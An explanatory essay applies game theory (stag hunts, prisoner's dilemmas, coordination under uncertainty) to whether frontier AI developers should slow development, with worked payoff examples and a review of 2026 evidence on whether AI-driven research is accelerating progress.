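# Fundamental and strategic uncertainty in decisions to slow frontier AI development

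## What are the two kinds of uncertainty?

Companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems can choose to improve them more slowly than they could. Whether that makes sense for any one of them depends on how fast and how dangerous AI progress has become and on what its rivals will do, and it cannot be sure of either. Economists call doubt about the state of the world *fundamental uncertainty*, and doubt about what other people will do and believe *strategic uncertainty*. Better measurements of AI progress can reduce a company's fundamental uncertainty but still leave it unsure what its competitors will do.

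Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how much of the company's research work AI now does. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. Suppose a developer's leaders suspect from figures like these that each generation of models is helping to build the next one faster. They could slow down and spend the time making their systems safer. If their suspicion is wrong, perhaps because human judgment about which experiments are worth running limits progress, they will have given up revenue and part of their lead for little benefit. If it is right but a competitor continues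 at full speed, the dangerous systems may arrive at nearly the same date anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer.

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported for the news site Axios that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. Fundamental and strategic uncertainty both affect whether a company that endorses a slower pace actually slows down.

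A *frontier developer* is a company or state programme building AI systems at or near the most capable level. *Slowing*, or *pacing*, means deliberately improving AI capabilities more slowly than one could, and a *pause* is the extreme case. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar distinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to slow the rate of improvement without halting model training. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable.

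*Self-accelerating progress* is AI progress that speeds up because AI does a growing share of AI research. People also call it *recursive self-improvement*, but definitions of that phrase vary. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is already under way. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." These claims don't conflict, because the definitions differ. For a developer deciding whether to slow, fundamental uncertainty is mainly doubt about whether progress is self-accelerating and how dangerous that would be. Strategic uncertainty is doubt about what other developers and states will do and what they believe about the developer.

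### Where the distinction comes from

Economists studied the distinction in their work on financial panics. *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty* (Morris and Shin, 2002) begins with a story from Lawrence Summers, who asked the American Economic Association in January 2000 to imagine that he was a borrower in an emerging market and that everyone in the audience had lent him money. Anyone who leaves $10 with him earns $1 if he stays solvent and loses the $10 if he goes bankrupt; anyone who withdraws today neither gains nor loses. Suppose he can survive as long as no more than a third of the lenders withdraw. Even if every lender knows this and agrees that the borrower is sound, each still has to guess how many of the others will stay, as depositors do at a healthy bank when they hear rumours of a run.

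Morris and Shin define strategic uncertainty as uncertainty about the actions and beliefs of others, including their beliefs about others' beliefs. They note that Adam Brandenburger made a similar distinction in 1996 between strategic uncertainty and "structural" uncertainty about the underlying facts. They take the phrase "reverberant doubt" from Douglas Hofstadter to describe how a small worry that the group's cooperation will break down grows as each member imagines the others having it.

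Their main result is that as everyone's private information about the facts becomes very precise, doubt about the facts can vanish while doubt about what the others will do stays exactly as large. This holds for a player at the *switching point*, where its own information leaves it indifferent between joining in and opting out.

In the model, each player has a slightly different cost of joining and joins if that cost is below the switching point. A player exactly at the switching point knows that everyone else's cost is close to its own, but not how its cost ranks among them. It therefore treats every possible share of joiners, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. Shrinking the differences between players does not reduce this uncertainty, because the ranking does not depend on the size of the gaps. Summers's borrower survives only if at least two thirds of the lenders stay, and a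 lender at the switching point puts the chance of that at one in three. Staying is then worthwhile only if the lender's stake is less than a third of what success would return. Summers's lenders stake $10 to get back $11, so in the model they all withdraw from a sound borrower. Summers had expected the good outcome to be fairly robust in this case.

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, point out that better private information increases strategic uncertainty only near the switching point, where, with one other player, the probability that the other joins in approaches 50%. Far from that point, better information makes the other player easier to predict, because someone who receives a strongly favourable signal can infer that the other probably received one too. (Their laboratory subjects departed from the theory, as discussed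 later.) Applied to AI, this suggests that a developer with overwhelming private evidence of danger could reasonably expect its rivals to be seeing something similar, but a developer with borderline evidence could not, however carefully it had measured.

### The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and common knowledge

Summers's lenders are playing a many-person version of the *stag hunt*. In the two-person version, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag. But a hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after hares gets nothing, so each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other does. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are therefore both stable outcomes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this structure a "trust dilemma" and applies it to a race between states to build superintelligence,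 AI that far exceeds human abilities. Because of the dangers, both states would do better to hold back together, but if one races, the other should too.

The *prisoner's dilemma* looks similar but works differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences for possessing firearms. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both stay silent than if both confess.

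The two games differ only in what a player prefers to do when certain that the other will cooperate. In a stag hunt the player prefers to keep hunting the stag, while in a prisoner's dilemma the player prefers to confess and go free. Assurance about the other side therefore solves the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) concluded from this that the stag hunt is the easier problem, since any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. Repetition is one such change. Players who expect to meet again can punish betrayal and reward cooperation, which may turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. AI companies compete again with every new model, but repetition helps less if they think one round could settle the whole contest.

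Even in a stag hunt, private willingness to cooperate may not be enough. A hunter also has to expect the other to cooperate, which depends on what the other expects of the first hunter, and so on. *Common knowledge* would end this regress. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks nobody else has. When one student says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each learns that the others know too.

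In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination as AI research accelerates. But companies could have common knowledge of the problem and still not know whether anyone will slow. Similarly, in Morris and Shin's model, when everyone knows the common part of the cost and only independent personal differences remain, there are two stable outcomes, one where players cooperate and one where nobody does.

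### When full knowledge would not change the choice

A developer may also race without being uncertain about anything, simply because it prefers to race while others slow. This is a *conflict of interest*. In the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for confessing requires only that each prisoner know his own payoffs. A thought experiment separates a conflict of interest from both kinds of uncertainty. If the developer would still race knowing everything about AI progress and its rivals, then neither uncertainty was what stopped it from slowing.

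Writers on AI disagree about which strategic situation frontier developers and states are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that the usual argument for racing to artificial general intelligence describes a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that argument. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states can be in any of four "worlds", depending on how bad losing control of the technology would be relative to the value of winning safely, and on the size of the gap between the two states.

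| World | Stable outcome | What stands in the way of a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Nothing |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each fears pausing while the other races |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than catastrophe |

Trust is a stag hunt, and it is the world where doubt about the other side can determine whether a player pauses or races. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not help.

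Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different route in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from pausing to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's system gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap grows. If the risk is low, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, both racing and pacing are stable. Both firms know how large the risk is, so the model contains no fundamental uncertainty, but in the middle range they could still end up racing because each expects the other to.

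These models suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty, though defined separately, are linked in practice. Facts about the technology determine which game the developers are playing, and therefore whether doubt about rivals matters. A company that does not know how dangerous the next systems will be also does not fully know what its rivals stand to gain by racing.

Monitoring can also remove a conflict of interest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each prefer mutual restraint to mutual advance. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Sufficient monitoring changes this, because a government that abandons restraint must then expect the other to find out and respond in time. Monitoring therefore reassures each government and also changes what it would want to do even if it were sure of the other's restraint.

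A company's statements about its own preferences are weaker evidence. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is close to a *conditional commitment*, a promise to slow if named rivals verifiably do the same, but Anthropic names no rivals and states an expectation rather than a promise. Taken at face value, the statement expresses the preference of a company in a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would gain most if others slowed and it did not, would also have good reason to publish it.

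### What developers and states can be open about

Calls for "transparency" in AI can mean openness about three things. One is the state of the technology: how capable AI systems are, how much of AI research they do, whether progress is speeding up, and what dangers come with it. The productivity figures in *When AI builds itself* are an example, and they most directly affect fundamental uncertainty.

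A second unknown is a rival's position and conduct: how capable its unreleased systems are, how fast it is improving them, and whether it keeps its safety commitments. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it becomes to abandon pacing. This delay is a form of *monitoring lag*, the time between a rival's change of pace and when others discover it. Amodei proposes to make conduct visible through *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to this in September 2026 and reported that the company had begun working with such evaluators by November.

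The last thing rivals can be open about is their intentions, meaning what they plan to do, under what conditions, and what they expect of everyone else. An evaluator can confirm that a company is developing slowly today and still have no way to measure what it will do next month if a competitor pulls ahead. Others have to infer the company's intentions from its past conduct, or from its public statements and conditional commitments, which are credible only to the extent that breaking them would harm the company.

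One publication, *When AI builds itself*, gives evidence about AI progress in general, reveals how much faster Anthropic believes it is working, and states when the company would expect to slow. A competitor who reads it might conclude that AI progress has become dangerous enough to justify slowing, or that Anthropic is pulling ahead and the competitor must hurry to keep up.

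## When does each kind keep a developer from slowing down?

Whether a developer slows depends on how likely it thinks self-acceleration is, how likely it thinks its rival is to slow, and what it stands to gain or lose in each case. Better evidence about AI progress might persuade one developer to slow when a promise from its rival would not, while another might respond only to the promise. An example with two developers shows when each kind of uncertainty keeps a developer from slowing.

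### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable developers each decide whether to slow down or continue at full speed, without seeing the other's decision. The table shows one developer's payoffs, where higher is better. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | Progress is self-accelerating | Progress is not self-accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0 | −1 |
| It continues, the rival slows | −6 | 2 |
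| Both continue | −10 | 0 |
| It slows, the rival continues | −12 | −4 |

If AI progress is self-accelerating, developing at full speed endangers everyone, and the danger is greater when both developers do it. A developer that slows alone does worst, because it still faces most of the danger and loses its competitive position. If progress is not self-accelerating, slowing costs revenue and does little to improve safety.

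Slowing leaves the developer better off than continuing in only one of the four possible situations, when progress is self-accelerating and the rival also slows. The developer then gets 0 instead of −6, a gain of 6. If progress is self-accelerating but the rival continues, slowing leaves the developer 2 worse off. If progress is not self-accelerating, slowing leaves it 3 worse off when the rival slows and 4 worse off when the rival continues.

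Let *p* be the chance, in the developer's view, that progress is self-accelerating, and *q* the chance that the rival slows. Assume for now that the two are independent. Weighting the four differences by their probabilities gives the expected gain from slowing:

6*pq* − 2*p*(1 − *q*) − 3(1 − *p*)*q* − 4(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 2*p* + *q* + 7*pq* − 4

The developer should slow if this is zero or more, which means if

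*q* ≥ (4 − 2*p*) / (1 + 7*p*)

The more likely self-acceleration is, the less confident the developer needs to be that its rival will slow. At *p* = 0.5 the rival must be at least 67% likely to slow, and at *p* = 0.8 only 36%. Below *p* = 1/3 the required *q* is more than 1, so even a guarantee that the rival will slow is not enough for the developer to slow. A developer that is certain of self-acceleration still needs *q* to be at least 1/4, so if *q* is lower, no evidence about AI progress is enough.

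The required *q* also depends on how bad a race would be. If the payoff when both continue were −11 instead of −10, a developer certain of self-acceleration would need *q* to be only 1/7. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes from the same relationship that even very imperfect checks on a rival could make restraint worthwhile.

### Which uncertainty binds?

One of the two uncertainties *binds* if resolving it in favour of slowing would change the developer's decision and resolving the other that way would not. The test is whether a developer that currently prefers to continue would slow if it knew that its rival would, and whether it would slow if it knew that progress was self-accelerating. The next table applies this test to five developers with the payoffs above.

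| *p* | *q* | Gain from slowing now | Gain if sure the rival slows | Gain if sure of self-acceleration | What holds the developer back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.44 | −1.20 | 5.20 | Fundamental uncertainty |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.74 | 5.10 | −0.40 | Strategic uncertainty |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −3.12 | −1.20 | −0.40 | Both, and it must resolve both |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Both, but resolving either is enough |
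| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 4.20 | 2.80 | Nothing, so it slows |

The developer in the first row already trusts its rival, so a treaty would not change its decision, but convincing measurements of self-acceleration would. The developer in the second row is nearly convinced that progress is self-accelerating, so more measurements would not help. It needs a reason to believe its rival will slow.

At *p* = *q* = 0.5, neither uncertainty binds in the strict sense, because resolving either one in favor of slowing would be enough to make the developer slow down. Even without certainty, raising *q* to 0.67 or *p* to 0.64 would be enough. If the developer could learn for certain whether progress was self-accelerating, half the time it would learn that it was not and would continue as before. On average, knowing the answer would be worth 1 point to the developer, and knowing the rival's choice would be worth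 0.75.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives a simpler case in which either kind of information could change the decision. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An assurance that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision, and so would evidence that the risk of losing control was above 20%.

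### When interests bind instead

Suppose the developer gets +1 instead of −6 by continuing when progress is self-accelerating and the rival slows, and the other payoffs stay the same. Slowing now leaves it 1 worse off than continuing in the only situation where slowing used to be better. Since it does worse by slowing in all four situations, no values of *p* and *q* can make slowing worthwhile. The developer's interests, rather than either kind of uncertainty, keep it from slowing.

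The change occurs because self-acceleration might also make winning more valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no arms control agreement would hold because the incentive to race ahead with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be too great. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and disputes this passage. *Against racing to AGI* replies that an intelligence explosion would also make losing control more likely, and that a developer gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its systems.

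Both effects are plausible, and the payoff depends on their relative size. Suppose winning is worth 4 and a catastrophe −16. If a developer that continues alone has an even chance of each, its expected payoff is −6. The payoff rises to +1 if self-acceleration raises the value of winning to 18, or if winning is still worth 4 but the chance of catastrophe is 15%. With the original values of 4 and −16, the sign changes at a 20% chance of catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general rule for this threshold. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a developer prefers to hold back alongside its rival only when the risk exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

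A developer's interests can therefore seem to keep it from slowing down when in fact it has only misjudged the danger. If it believes the risk is 15% and it is really 50%, better evidence would change what it wants to do, so its problem is still fundamental uncertainty.

Small changes in the payoff from continuing alone also matter while it is still negative. At −1, a developer certain of self-acceleration would need *q* to be at least 2/3 to slow, and one certain that its rival would slow too would need *p* to be at least 3/4. Both thresholds rise as the payoff approaches zero, and at zero or above slowing never does better than continuing.

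### When doubt about the facts feeds doubt about rivals

So far *p* and *q* have been independent, but a rival probably sees some of the same evidence and makes a similar calculation. With the original payoffs, the expected gain from slowing is 2*p* + *q* − 4, plus 7 times the chance that progress is self-accelerating *and* the rival slows. That chance is higher if the rival responds to the evidence than if it is equally likely to slow for unrelated reasons. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and independent, the chance is 25%, and the developer should continue. If the rival is instead 80% likely to slow when progress is self-accelerating and 20% likely when it is not, it still slows half the time overall, but the chance of both together rises to 40%, and the developer should slow.

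Evidence of self-acceleration could also make a rival race harder, if the rival pays more attention to the prize than to the danger. Suppose new measurements raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.8. The developer should slow if *q* stays at 0.5, but if the rival responds by racing harder and *q* falls to 0.3, the developer should still continue, despite being much more worried about AI progress.

The rival also has to guess what the developer will do. Suppose both have the original payoffs and both know this, but each has its own slightly different estimate of *p*. A developer whose estimate is below 1/3 will continue whatever it expects of its rival. One whose estimate is 0.34 would slow if it were 98% sure that its rival would too. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is below 1/3 the rival will continue. The developer at 0.34 therefore continues. A developer at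 0.35 can expect rivals at 0.34 to continue, so it continues too, and the same reasoning applies to higher estimates until *p* is about 0.64, where a 50% chance that the rival slows is enough. This is the reasoning behind Morris and Shin's switching point. Both developers would do better if both slowed than if both continued whenever *p* is above 1/11. If each were sure of the other, they could keep to a joint slowdown once *p* is above 1/3. But small private differences in their estimates can stop them until *p* reaches about 0.64, and even above that they may both continue if each expects the other to.

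A developer's own choice can also change *q*. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race, because it gives them a reason to fear being left behind and may convince them that mutual restraint is impossible. In the example with *p* = 0.5, slowing is the better choice if the rival is 58% likely to slow when the developer slows and 42% likely when it continues. With the payoff of +1, this difference of 16 percentage points would lead even a developer certain of self-acceleration to slow, despite the conflict of interest. But the developer's choice can influence the rival this way only if the rival can observe it and respond before the race is over.

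### Is the real game a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

Even with the original payoffs, the developers' beliefs determine which game they are playing. If both put *p* below 9%, each would rather they both continue than both slow down. Between 9% and 33% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would gain from a joint slowdown but each would do better by breaking it. Above 33% they are in a stag hunt. Published models of the AI race also describe different games, and they differ mainly in which harms from racing they count.

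*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how strong the rivalry is. Making AI safer slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses for safety becomes less secure whatever its rival does. As a result, both countries reduce safety to the minimum. The paper describes the same pressure among competing AI companies.

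Suppose a country's capability reaches 10 at full speed and 6 if it slows, and ψ is 1.5. Each country gets −3 if both slow and −5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets −9. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is below 1, it no longer is, because both countries do better when both race than when both slow. The formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe that would affect both countries. Catalini and colleagues do treat misaligned AI as a danger to the world, but they leave it out of the countries' calculations because they think a country sees defeat by a rival as the more immediate threat.

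Suppose a race by either country also imposes an expected loss on both. If that loss is greater than 4, the country that would have gained by racing alone prefers to slow if its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include a shared loss of this kind in their model, which can produce either game. Two countries each choose whether to develop artificial general intelligence at a baseline pace or accelerate. Suppose arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 2, before subtracting the shared loss. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 2 and a stag hunt if it is above 2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium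 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to pause. In their model, the 15% risk of catastrophe arises only if the winner was racing. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, racing against a paused rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Their formulas give two thresholds. If the catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

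Greater technological uncertainty can make restraint easier in this model. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of it, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is less sure that its extra speed will win. In the worked example, however, doubt about whether progress is self-accelerating discourages slowing. Fundamental uncertainty can therefore encourage or discourage slowing, depending on whether a developer doubts that racing would bring victory or doubts the danger.

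The models also differ on what happens to a state that slows alone. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full shared harm as soon as either accelerates. A country that expects its rival to accelerate cannot reduce the danger by holding back, so it always accelerates too. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on how careful the winner is. A state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning safely, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, that chance is worth more than a better chance of winning dangerously. If Roussel and colleagues are right, strategic uncertainty stops mattering at very high levels of danger, although in the worked example it matters at every level.

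The papers also differ on what a joint slowdown leads to. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause, so a state that pauses alongside its rival has no race to lose. Fear of losing affects how much assurance a state needs, but it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues, like Abraham and colleagues, assume that someone eventually wins even if both sides hold back, so the size of the winner's advantage helps determine which game the states are in. This assumption seems closer to the slowdowns frontier developers have proposed, since a developer that slows expects to keep competing.

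*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The paper first lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of risks such as nuclear instability and AI that escapes control. Each side still does better by racing. The paper then lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not be large enough to dominate a rival that can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, a side that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. To turn the game into a stag hunt, the payoff for racing alone would have to be below 3. The paper's stronger argument for restraint is that a state can influence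 whether its rival races.

The two models lead to different policies. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the aim should not be to slow down. They want developers and governments to invest in ways for people to check what AI systems do, and they propose that democracies make market access depend on meeting verifiable safety standards. This would make safety profitable, which is necessary in a prisoner's dilemma. For a stag hunt, Abraham and colleagues argue that the two countries would need both common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify each other's commitments.

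Abraham and colleagues find that, in a many-round version of their model, countries can hold back even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided they benefit enough from the baseline pace in the meantime. Those interim benefits matter less when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to arrive in any given round, so if self-acceleration brings AGI closer, it could weaken cooperation just as the danger grows.

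On balance, the case for a stag hunt is stronger if developers take the danger as seriously as some of their leaders say they do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Under its rule, that would be enough for a stag hunt if catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But a developer's decision to slow depends on how much risk slowing would remove. If the risk would be 10% at full speed and 8% at a slower pace, only 2 percentage points count in favour of slowing. The people who decide may also have different payoffs from their company or country. One reader of the post pointed out that someone who hopes AI will cure ageing within their lifetime has a personal reason to hurry.

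Rivals can also disagree about which game they are in, which creates strategic uncertainty. In the original example, a developer with *p* = 0.5 needs to be at least 67% sure that its rival will slow down to do so itself. If it thinks there is more than one chance in three that the rival sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, it will continue, even if the rival is willing to slow down.

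## How sure can anyone be that AI progress is accelerating itself?

By early December 2026 there was strong evidence that frontier AI was improving faster than a year or two earlier. There was weaker evidence that research done by AI was the main reason, and Anthropic had kept much of that evidence secret. Nobody had shown that progress would keep speeding up if developers stopped adding chips and people.

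A developer can accept that AI progress is speeding up but doubt that AI is contributing much, since companies may be buying more chips or have found a better training method. It can also accept that AI is making research faster but doubt that this will last, since the remaining problems may get harder more quickly than AI gets better at solving them. Self-accelerating progress is also *self-sustaining* if it would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and no extra people. Self-sustaining progress is more dangerous because safety work would have less and less time to catch up.

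Speed alone is not enough to tell whether AI progress is accelerating itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid even though each improvement adds little to the next, and a loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

### Is progress faster?

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record was 153 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and 159 in March 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174. The record therefore rose about 21 points in a year, compared with an average of about 14 a year since September 2024.

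Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions, so some of the acceleration in the other three measures may reflect what developers chose to train for.

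Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers,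 which may not represent messier work.

OpenAI's evidence comes instead from *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

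*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. The standard formulas relating loss to computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

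The sevenfold figure probably overstates the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the new rate looks steep partly because the old one was slow. OpenAI also tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, although the blog doubts this. If the 0.76 model dates from about autumn 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.04 a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is twice the rate before February 2026 and about a quarter of the rate after it.

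Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall. OpenAI's models therefore improved rapidly by other means in the years when their loss barely changed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve also falls over time, and Kaplan gives the omission of reinforcement learning as a drawback of relying on loss.

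Together, these measurements strongly suggest that progress has sped up. They fit a 1.4- to 2-fold increase over the past year better than a sevenfold one.

### Is AI's own research work the cause?

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and the company's engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024, but their research output may not have grown as much.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold figure might imply for research output, which depends on code and on other work such as thinking and planning experiments. If researchers used to divide their time equally between the two, then in a standard economic model, multiplying code output by eight and leaving the rest unchanged multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This multiplier barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for the other work. But it falls to about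 2 if AI needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job and speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain for each researcher. The effect on the company's progress is smaller, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to calculate that a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would make research overall about 1.8 times as fast.

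Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. In February 2026 METR reported signs of a speed-up in a later trial but considered the data very weak evidence of its size, partly because of which developers had taken part. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, it concluded that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, given the small sample and the way the questions were framed. One member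 of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated during 2026 that AI was doubling the speed of coding, with a 4% speed-up as something like a lower bound. That estimate drew on METR's trial results and a survey of Anthropic's staff, among other evidence.

Tests of particular research skills give a clearer picture of what AI can do. Anthropic regularly gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

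Choosing what to try next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. In 64% of these cases, another Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

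Anthropic acknowledged in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, in both engineering and research. This is stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers soon than against AI speeding them up, since a company can gain a great deal from a fast assistant even if it has to check the assistant's judgement.

The most direct estimate of AI's contribution is in METR's assessment of Anthropic, which tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

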